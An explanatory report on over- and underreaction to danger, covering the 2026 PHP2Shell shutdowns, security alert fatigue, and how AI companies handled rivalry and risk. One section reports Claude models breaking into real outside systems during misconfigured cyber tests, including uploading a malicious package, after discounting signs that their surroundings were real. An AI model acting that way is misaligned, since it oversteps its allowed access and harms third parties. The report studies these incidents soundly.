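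Neither was an overreaction in the sense of a bad bet if the expected benefits exceeded the costs, as they plausibly did. Maor uses "overreaction" more broadly, to include policies that ministers themselves consider out of proportion or describe in extravagant terms. Such policies work best when the danger comes from people's fears. A sweeping guarantee might calm customers who are emptying their accounts after a rumour about AI-driven theft, but it would not repair a flaw in the bank's software.

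Maor suggests on his website that politicians who depend on voters may put visible effect ahead of cost, because a distrustful public may not accept a milder response as sufficient. He also thinks a disproportionate policy can help them politically by damaging their rivals.

Maor's example of deliberate underreaction is Britain's approach to adapting to climate change. The government chose "no-regret" measures that would be of some use in many possible futures but were not the best for any of them. Maor counts the policy as a failure because the measures were inadequate when the winter floods came. Forecasters had predicted these floods, which makes his criticism stronger, since a flood alone would not prove that the policy was a bad choice.

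Governments that underreact on purpose and governments that are avoiding a decision both often say they are waiting for more information. Before calling a policy deliberate, Maor wants evidence that policymakers saw it as disproportionate, set its details so that a disproportionate result was very likely, and debated it carefully. That requires first-hand accounts from the people involved. A minister who asks for more evidence before regulating AI agents may have weighed the consequences and chosen to wait, or may be unable to face the choice, and the speech will sound the same in either case.

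## How have security teams responded to the flood of flaws found by AI?

On 21 October 2026, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline because researchers using AI had shown that an old problem in PHP was far more dangerous than anyone had thought. PHP's developers had noticed the problem in 2024 but failed to agree on a fix, a delay that comes close to paralysis. Shutting down was probably a reasonable bet for many of these organizations, though it looked like panic to some observers.

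### Why the fix stalled

In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the problems the auditors reported, a developer noticed signs of another, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers. Nobody could find a way to attack a website through the new problem, and the developers had others to deal with that were clearly harmful.

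The security team came up with several fixes, but each had a drawback. Some would break existing software, and others required so many outside developers to change their code that coordinating them seemed impossible. The team decided by consensus and "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice". Work on the fix stalled and restarted for months.

Consensus makes this kind of delay likely when every option has a drawback. If five people each have an 80% chance of accepting a fix and judge independently, all five accept it only about 33% of the time, but at least three accept it about 94% of the time. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the security team is changing its process so that a majority can decide. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, adds that the foundation now expects a fix stuck on hard trade-offs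 to reach its leaders much sooner. This change was meant to correct a specific fault, so it is not a sign of rigidity, even though threatened organizations also move decisions upwards.

Fear of choosing badly was only one cause. Few developers knew that part of PHP well enough to fix it, and those who did had other work. The industry also usually solves such problems only when someone is close to exploiting them, Reinboth writes in *Die KI-Hackingwelle, verständlich erklärt*, an explainer in the German magazine Krautreporter. Waiting made sense when few people had the skill to build an attack and easier targets were plentiful, but it became risky once AI could supply some of the skill.

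Earlier in 2026 the foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organizations, and in May it had created a security team. It then joined an OpenAI programme in which the security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported that outsiders could use the 2024 problem to run their own commands on a server. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz sent another report on 24 August.

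From then on the fix was the foundation's top priority, and it was ready in about ten weeks. By that time the developers had proof of the danger and several people working on the fix full time, so their speed doesn't show whether fear, the consensus rule or a lack of staff had delayed them earlier.

### The leak and the shutdowns

The maintainers meant to give the fix to the largest web hosts first and publish it on 22 October. On the afternoon of 20 October, the reference numbers of two related flaws began circulating online. Calif then mistakenly published a video of a working attack, and copies spread even after the firm deleted it. Early the next morning, Chainguard, a secured-software supplier that had received the fix in advance, released it to its customers. The maintainers published the fix for everyone later that day.

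The foundation accuses Chainguard of letting attackers study the fix while other users were still waiting for it. According to Reinboth, Chainguard's explanation is that it had found the flaws itself using AI. Reinboth attributes many of the shutdowns to this early release, which left administrators too little time to update. The early release can't fully explain the shutdowns, because Dutch officials had started gathering information the night before.

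By early afternoon on 21 October the Dutch government had shut off MijnOverheid, its portal for citizens, and DigiD, the login for public services. The parliament, the data protection authority and some systems of the news agency ANP also went offline, according to *Government websites taken offline over hacking vulnerabilities* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Dutch cyber security centre closed its own site too, as a precaution according to its notice, *Our website is temporarily unavailable* (NCSC-NL).

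Britain followed by ordering dozens of official websites offline. Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that the purpose was to protect data (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). Reinboth counts 32 affected British public services, and also lists London's Metropolitan Police, the port of Rotterdam, the Belgian foreign ministry, the German administration's IT provider and Japan's largest bank. All of them acted because they feared being hacked, not in response to an actual hack.

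Some security specialists now call the month "Black October", after the stock market crash of October 1929. The name also covers attacks through flaws outside PHP, which hit more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America, as well as governments and hospitals elsewhere. Officials who heard about PHP therefore had other reasons to be nervous. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, notes that hackers used AI in some of the incidents, while human error caused others.

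Countries reacted differently to the same warning. The Dutch response was more drastic than most, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026). Bert Hubert, a Dutch cybersecurity expert cited in the article, thought this was because Dutch specialists had good contacts with journalists, policymakers take a danger seriously once it is in the news, and a recent attack on the supermarket chain Albert Heijn had made people more alert. If he is right, the difference came partly from how the warning spread rather than from how much danger each country was in.

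### When closing a website is a good bet

An operator who cannot update at once should go offline if the chance of a break-in, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the cost of being offline:

chance of break-in × loss > cost of downtime

A company that would lose $40,000 by closing for a day and $2 million in a break-in should close if it thinks the chance of a break-in that day is above 2%, which is $40,000 divided by $2 million. At 5%, staying open has an expected cost of $100,000, more than the loss from closing. At 1%, the expected cost is $20,000, so the company should stay open.

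Organizations have very different thresholds. The figures in this table are invented.

| Organization | Cost of a day offline | Loss from a break-in | Chance above which it should close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sports club whose site holds no personal data | $500 | $5,000 | 10% |
| An online shop | $40,000 | $2 million | 2% |
| A government login service | $3 million | $1 billion | 0.3% |

The login service should close at a 1% chance, while the club should stay open at 9%. Closing the login service mostly harms people who cannot file a tax return or see a medical bill that day, and the calculation should count that harm as much as harm to the government.

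Even a good decision to close will usually look unnecessary afterwards. If 100 companies like the shop each face a 5% chance of a break-in, closing all of them for a day costs $4 million, while leaving them open costs $10 million on average. Closing is better, yet about 95 of the 100 would not have been broken into if they had stayed open. Their managers will have to explain a $40,000 loss with no visible benefit.

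The rule needs a correction if closing removes only part of the risk, for example because an attacker is already inside or can get in through another device. Suppose the chance of a successful attack is 3% if the shop stays open and 1.5% if it closes. Closing then prevents an expected loss of $30,000 but costs $40,000, so it isn't worthwhile even though 3% is above the threshold.

Shorter closures can be worthwhile even when a break-in is much less likely. If the shop needs three hours to install the fix, closing for that time costs $5,000 and is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in during those hours is more than 0.25%. A manager who considers only whole-day closures might reject a three-hour closure that was clearly worth it.

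### What operators knew on the day

Experts expected attackers to move fast on the two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cyber agency BSI, as saying its planning had assumed "a much faster track of the attackers". In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026), the security journalist Zack Whittaker admits he had expected a wave of mass hacks.

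Attempts to exploit the flaw had also begun before the fix was public. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first to 17 October. Amazon recorded it on a decoy server, set up by security researchers to attract attackers, and could not say whether it would have worked on a real server. The network company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by the following day.

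As of 21 October, neither the PHP Foundation nor the US cyber agency CISA had seen a successful attack using the flaws. But one security startup built a working attack in less than a day, so there was no guarantee that this would last.

A manager at the online shop could have estimated a 20% chance that attackers had a reliable method that day and a 25% chance that, if they did, they would reach the shop before it updated. The combined chance of 5% would have been enough to justify closing. A colleague who put both chances at 10% would have arrived at 1% and kept the shop open. Both estimates were reasonable, and neither person could have told from the warnings which was right.

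Britain's cyber security centre treated going offline as a last resort. It told organizations to find the affected systems and update them, starting with those exposed to the internet. If they couldn't update, they should try the developers' temporary protections, and if those would take too long, they should consider going offline. An operator who went offline after following these steps had looked at the alternatives first, which is evidence against rigidity.

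Operators reopening once they were protected would also be evidence against it. MoveTheNeedle.news itself closed on 21 October and came back after its IT specialist installed the update. It would be harder to defend an organization that stayed closed for days after updating, without suspecting that an attacker had already got in. A closure like the sports club's would also be harder to defend, unless it lasted only the few minutes needed to install the fix.

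### What has happened since

The argument that the world overreacted was strongest on 26 October, when there were still no public reports of a successful attack on a real organization. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes how researchers withdrew or softened earlier warnings. Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP, then said it could not confirm this. The successful attacks were on decoys, including 35 on machines that a researcher had set up to be easy to attack.

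One laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from about 600 internet addresses, an average of more than 80 per address. This total was not very informative, because repeated attempts on the same target do not put more targets at risk. It was more worrying that 171 of the addresses had gone beyond probing and were sending code.

On the same day, CISA added the flaws to its list of those that attackers were using and gave federal agencies until 29 October to install the fix. By then the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Another firm, Dream, described a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers had started with about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed them down to 240 targets. They broke into 24, two of which appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government.

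Dream's report gives reason to take the flaws seriously, but little reason to close websites. The attackers got in through firewalls that contained PHP, so a public body that took its website down could still have had an exposed firewall. Most of the attacks were on 23 and 24 October, when the fix had been public for two days. Searching for PHP in their other equipment, which the British centre had also recommended, would have helped these organizations more.

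The known victims are still very few compared with the number of possible targets. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. If each had a 2% chance of a break-in, there would have been about 100,000 break-ins in a day. Victims often hide or miss attacks, and many operators had updated or closed, but the average chance was probably nowhere near 2%. But a government department is not an average target. The campaign that Dream described broke into one in ten of the firewalls on its final list, then concentrated on the two linked to the government.

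The operators could not have known any of this on 21 October, so it doesn't make their decisions that day wrong. Whittaker points out that the low number of victims was partly luck, since the flaws turned out to be hard to exploit. Preparation also helped, because the largest hosts had the fix before the public did. Whittaker thinks the coordinated release worked, while the foundation describes it as disrupted. Both may be right, since the largest hosts had already received most of the benefit before the leak.

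The danger has not ended either. On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a flaw related to PHP2Shell. A week later the port of Rotterdam, which had taken systems offline in October, said that hackers had stolen its employees' names and contact details. Greig (2026), in *Port of Rotterdam investigating theft of employee data*, gives no cause. Nothing so far connects the theft with PHP, so it does not show that the port was right to worry or that its precautions failed.

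A better test would compare the number of break-ins at organizations that closed with the number at similar ones that stayed open without updating. This would measure how dangerous staying open was, but not how dangerous it looked at the time. To learn how dangerous it looked, investigators would need any estimates that officials wrote down on 20 and 21 October.

### Installing fixes in a hurry

Installing fixes quickly also has risks. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft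 said AI did not cause its outage, but the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

That is one official's explanation for one of the outages, and it does not show that panic over AI caused the whole cluster. The explanation is plausible, though, because companies normally test an update before installing it in case it stops other software from working, and a company that skips the test accepts that risk.

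Skipping the test is also a bet. If an untested update has a 5% chance of taking the online shop down for a day, and the shop has a 1.5% chance of a break-in during three days of testing, skipping the test costs an average of $2,000 and waiting costs $30,000. The shop should therefore install the update at once. A payments network might lose $50 million from a day's outage and $100 million from a break-in. With the same chances, skipping the test costs it an average of $2.5 million and waiting $1.5 million, so it should test first.

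Requiring everyone to install critical fixes immediately will therefore be right for only some organizations. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit but has not sped up defence. Yang hopes that AI may eventually install fixes automatically without interrupting normal operations. If AI made testing faster, the payments network would no longer have to choose between the two risks.

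### Months of extra work

Many security staff had to work out which warnings mattered. Armadin's analysts spent days on purported exploits that often didn't work, and Sabin found similar pressure at other companies. At Palo Alto Networks, demand for help after attacks rose by double digits in six weeks, and its subcontractors had no spare capacity. Investigations that one consultant could once handle now needed five to 20 people, so the company was moving staff from other projects.

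The size of the investigations matters more than their number. If a firm gets 10% more cases and each needs five consultants instead of one, it needs five and a half times as many consultants. No firm can hire that quickly, which helps explain why Armadin and others are trying to automate some of the work.

AI has also made it easier to report flaws that turn out not to be real. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to check and group reports, but a person still makes every decision.

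The strain was there before October. ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT security and auditing, surveyed 1,800 cybersecurity professionals around the world for its 2026 report. Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* (2026) summarized the results in September:

- 68% said their job had become more stressful over the past five years.
- 71% blamed the increasingly complex threats they face, up from 63% a year earlier.
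- 52% complained of unrealistic expectations or too much work.
- 52% said people in the profession were leaving because of stress, up from 47%.
- 39% thought their security department was somewhat underfunded, and another 16% thought it was significantly underfunded. The second figure was 14% a year earlier.

If the previous survey was about as large, the rise from 47% to 52% is too big to be chance, but the rise from 14% to 16% could easily be. Respondents may not have been typical of the profession, and people who had already quit were unlikely to answer. Respondents were also describing why colleagues leave, so their answers are not a count of people who left. Only 35% had seen more attacks than the year before, so a larger number of attacks does not fully explain the stress.

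### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many warnings, most of them false, that they stop checking them properly. A company can easily cause it by accident. Suppose its software examines 100,000 events a day, of which ten are real attacks. The software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other events. Analysts then get about 1,009 alerts a day, of which only nine are real, so someone who dismissed every alert without looking would be right more than 99% of the time.

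Researchers have measured alert fatigue carefully in medicine, where computer systems warn doctors about drugs and overdue tests. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a visit, the clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder, and repeated reminders made them less likely still. Workload alone had no detectable effect. If the same is true of security analysts, hiring more of them would not cure alert fatigue, and companies would do better to remove false and repeated alerts. But the result may not carry over, because a doctor who ignores a vaccination reminder is in a different position from an analyst who fears missing an attack.

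A related idea, security fatigue, concerns ordinary computer users. In 2016 Brian Stanton and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a study based on 40 interviews, in which many people said they were tired of constant warnings and passwords. Some had become resigned and felt they had no control over what happened to their data. This sounds more like fatalism than the habit of dismissing false alerts. A company could have both problems, with weary employees clicking on bad links and weary analysts missing the alerts that follow.

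### Staff shortage, rigidity or helplessness?

A team that has fallen behind may simply need more people. It may also be suffering from alert fatigue, threat rigidity or learned helplessness. Alerts go unanswered and fixes arrive late in every case, so these problems look similar from outside, but they leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What the team's records should show | What should help |
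|---|---|---|
| Staff shortage | Everyone is busy and the backlog grows, but staff handle the alerts they reach well. | More people or less work |
| Alert fatigue | Staff dismiss alerts within seconds, and miss more real ones after a run of false ones. | Fewer false alerts, even with the same staff |
| Threat rigidity | The team keeps to its old method after learning that it doesn't work, and more decisions wait for the head. | Contrary information that reaches the people deciding, and more freedom to act on it |
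| Learned helplessness | After failures they could not prevent, staff stop trying methods that work for a similar team. | Seeing their own actions change the result |

The evidence from October mostly points to a shortage of resources. The people Sabin interviewed were overworked but were trying new methods. Companies moved staff to the problem, so they did not show resource rigidity. Assigning those staff to the same kind of investigation could still be routine rigidity, but the turn to automation is evidence against that. In the survey, 55% of respondents called their departments underfunded, which is also consistent with a shortage.

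This evidence is one-sided, however. Most of the people interviewed work for companies that sell help after attacks, so they have a commercial reason to stress high demand. The interviews are also likely to miss people who have disengaged. An analyst who stopped caring in August would not have been pulled into an emergency team in October, and would be unlikely to volunteer for an interview about it.

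Slow patching is also weak evidence of fear. The analysis of internet addresses running PHP found at least 758,000 with versions that the project no longer maintains. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a fix. The owners of those old versions had stopped updating before anyone alarmed them, so threat rigidity cannot explain why they stopped. Many may not know that they run PHP.

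A shortage can turn into one of the other problems. If two of ten analysts leave because of stress, the other eight each have to take on 25% more work, which may drive out a third. People may also learn from a shortage that their effort makes no difference. A team that receives 100 alerts a day and can check 60 falls 40 further behind each day, even if it catches every real attack. If its manager reports only the backlog, the team hears only about its failure to keep up. Also reporting how many attacks the team stopped would take almost no effort, and might show staff that their actions matter.

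An employer could find out which problem it has by planting realistic test attacks among the ordinary alerts and counting how many each shift catches. It could then give one shift extra analysts, give another a better filter, and leave a third unchanged. If only the extra analysts help, the team was short of people. If the filter helps just as much, alert fatigue is the likelier explanation. If neither helps, the employer should find out whether staff still believe it is possible to catch an attack, and whether anyone listens when someone suggests a different method.

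## How do AI companies respond to danger and to rivals?

AI companies fear both falling behind a rival and causing harm with their own systems, and reducing either risk tends to increase the other. They have usually responded to rivals within weeks by reassigning staff and postponing projects. For years they responded to danger mostly with written policies, but in 2026 some also held back models and gave outsiders access.

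### "Code red" at Google and OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About three weeks later, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" because people might use chatbots instead of the search engine that earned most of Google's money. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved teams to AI products. Google's founders, who had left daily management three years earlier, joined meetings about the response. By January 2023, Google was planning more than 20 new products and had created a fast track through the reviews that checked whether its AI was fair and ethical.

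Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories. Google took much longer to catch up, but by November 2025 its Gemini 3 model was good enough to alarm OpenAI.

On 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". He asked staff for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). His memo set up daily calls among the teams responsible and encouraged people to switch projects temporarily, Invezz (2025) reported. Altman postponed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI had already declared a "code orange", the next level down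 in urgency, over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, ten days after the memo. The code red can't have produced it, because Altman promised in the same memo to release a new reasoning model the following week, as Gizmodo reported. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, so the delay to advertising lasted only weeks.

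These episodes partly match threat rigidity. Managers concentrated on one rival, senior people took over decisions, and OpenAI set aside newer projects to work on its main product. But both companies moved people quickly, so neither showed resource rigidity. Google also changed a routine, though that routine was a safeguard. Staw and colleagues expected threatened organizations to add rules and approvals, but a company that fears a faster rival has a reason to remove them, because approvals take time.

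The evidence comes mostly from leaked memos and unnamed employees. It shows what managers ordered, but not which alternatives they considered or whether anyone objected.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. It defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would need. If Anthropic's models outgrew its safeguards, the policy would require the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

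The table shows the changes that matter most here. The history comes from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | It kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three. |
| 2.2, May 2025 | It no longer required its next security level to stop sophisticated insiders. It began to apply that level the same month. |
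| 3.0, February 2026 | It replaced the promise to pause with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. |
| 3.1, April 2026 | It made explicit that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. |
| 3.4, July 2026 | It decided that AI would not cross the threshold for speeding up AI research if overall progress stayed steady or slowed. |

Most of these changes gave Anthropic more freedom, which could mean that the company was giving in to competition or learning which rules worked. The first year offers some evidence that it was learning. In its notes on earlier versions, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some standard techniques out of others. It concluded that testing every three months made teams rush, and a longer interval was a reasonable remedy.

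The change in February 2026 was much bigger. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it:

- Tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
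- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so a warning from one company was unlikely to bring rules for all.
- One company could probably not provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company said it had considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. Anthropic described its options and explained its choice, so its response was not rigid in the sense used here, even if it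 chose badly.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had gone back on its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he notes that one abandoned commitment was not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. This is a serious criticism, because a promise to pause is meant to bind a company when the promise becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic knew it had rivals when it wrote the first version of the policy.

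Anthropic's current policy still promises delay in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors that have or will soon have such a model have strong safety measures, and that Anthropic's are worse. The policy makes no such promise for a close race against careless rivals, the case where people worry most about racing.

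### Slowing down without a promise

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down anyway. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If more computing power and better methods usually bring a ninefold gain each year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9).

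On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The main reasons were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the company's alignment work. He said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones.

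Amodei wrote that American AI companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably lacked the clear lead that would have triggered the policy's promise of delay, and it seems to have paused voluntarily. The old promise would still have been useful, because other companies and governments could have planned around it. They can't rely on a voluntary pause in the same way, since managers can end it whenever they like, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the reason was safety or money.

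### Holding back Mythos and disclosing break-ins

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to everyone because it judged the model to be much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, it gave selected organizations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

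The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If rivals would otherwise have needed about seven months to catch up, a delay of about two months gave defenders a useful head start in exchange for two months of lost sales. The restriction was probably a good bet given what Anthropic knew. It was also a middle option between releasing the model and shelving it, which people who act in panic or avoid a decision seldom find.

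Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left them connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything in these four cases. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

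Anthropic investigated and published a conclusion that reflected badly on its own models, which is evidence against threat rigidity. Disclosure is limited evidence, though, because outsiders cannot count the incidents a company chose not to disclose. A company may also publish early because it expects the victims to find out.

### Letting outsiders in

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each publishes independently on an agreed subject, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

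An outside assessor can correct the narrowing of information that threat rigidity predicts, because the company's managers don't control what the assessor notices. But competition limits what assessors can tell everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a separate assessment in which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might speed up other AI developers. This is a good reason, since speeding everyone up would also be dangerous, but readers have to take the conclusions on trust. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

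These arrangements are only weeks old. The best sign that they work would be a company delaying a launch because an assessor found something its own staff had missed.

### When red teams find something expensive

A red team attacks its own company's systems to find faults before anyone else does. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did this work on generative AI or were close to it. The interviewees worked for technology companies, universities, outside testing firms and government projects, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

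Eleven participants said their organizations brought in the red team only after building the software, and four said this sometimes happened just before release. By then, fixing a deep fault meant rebuilding part of the product and missing the launch date. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders (the "blue team") win to avoid trouble later. A red team testing weather software paused sensors linked to its AI system. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop, and the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

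Ren and colleagues call this "organizational resistance" and use "inertia" for a different problem, in which red teamers know the developers and their methods so well that they attack only in predictable ways. They also found companies that did just enough to satisfy regulators. One employee of an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry so that regulators would target another company.

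The managers who stopped the tests had received contrary information and refused to act on it, which is better evidence of rigidity than most cases provide. But they seem to have understood the information, and they were protecting a deadline, so showing such managers more test results would probably not help. Ren and colleagues recommend testing from the start of a project, which might help because faults are cheaper to fix then.

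Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common this is, and most of the participants did not work for companies at the frontier of AI. Anthropic says its own red-teaming has improved. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal in October, about three months early, by automating the work. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and the result doesn't show whether the company would delay a product to fix a fault it found.

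### Agreeing on a speed limit

Rivals can slow down together only if each can tell whether the others are doing so. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed judging this partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of its training. He suggested that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

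Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but saw three drawbacks.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149 on a combined measure of ability, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

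Companies could also make their loss look worse without weakening their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text but could still be good at science.

Limiting only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended goals. Phoenix says Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

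Kaplan would also track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has a stake in which measure is adopted, but Larsen and colleagues, who work for neither company, make some of the same objections. They still think the limit would be better than nothing.

The exchange is evidence against threat rigidity. Both companies published figures that laboratories rarely share, and Kaplan considered how a simple rule might fail before anyone adopted it. A limit on one number would have made everyone watch that number, much as the insurance company's security team in the earlier example watched passwords while files left through the AI agent.

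### Why race on despite the fear?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly. The leaders of other large AI companies supported the call, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. But all of these companies are still building more capable models. There are at least three possible explanations. The companies may be rigid, they may be trapped in a race that none can leave on its own, or they may sincerely believe that leading the field makes AI safer.

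The trap is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down. The payoffs in the table are invented. Two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion. They split it equally if they move at the same speed, but if only one races, it gets $80 billion. The chance of a disaster is 5% if both slow down, 20% if one races and 25% if both race. Each payoff is a company's share of the market minus its expected cost from a disaster, in billions of dollars.

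| Cost of a disaster to the company | The company's choice | Payoff if its rival slows | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Slow down | 45 | 0 |
| $100 billion | Race | 60 | 25 |
| $300 billion | Slow down | 35 | −40 |
| $300 billion | Race | 20 | −25 |

If a disaster would cost each company $100 billion, racing is better whatever the rival does, because a company gets 60 instead of 45 if its rival slows and 25 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 25 each, although they would have gotten 45 each if both had slowed. If a disaster would cost $300 billion, a company does better by slowing when its rival slows and by racing when its rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In this example, it arises when the cost is between $200 billion and $600 billion. Above that, slowing is better whatever the rival does.

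Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would break a voluntary agreement, so they need an enforced rule. Companies in an assurance game mainly need proof that the others are slowing down, which a shared measure could provide.

Anthropic describes its situation more like an assurance game, since it promises to match competitors that adopt strong safety measures and says it cannot commit to such measures alone. Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation, according to Semafor. OpenAI's call for national legislation, Pachocki's proposal of common limits, and the length of Anthropic's new waiting period fit either game. Anthropic's period is 14 days, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). A company that fears falling behind would take small steps alone and ask for larger ones to be required of everyone.

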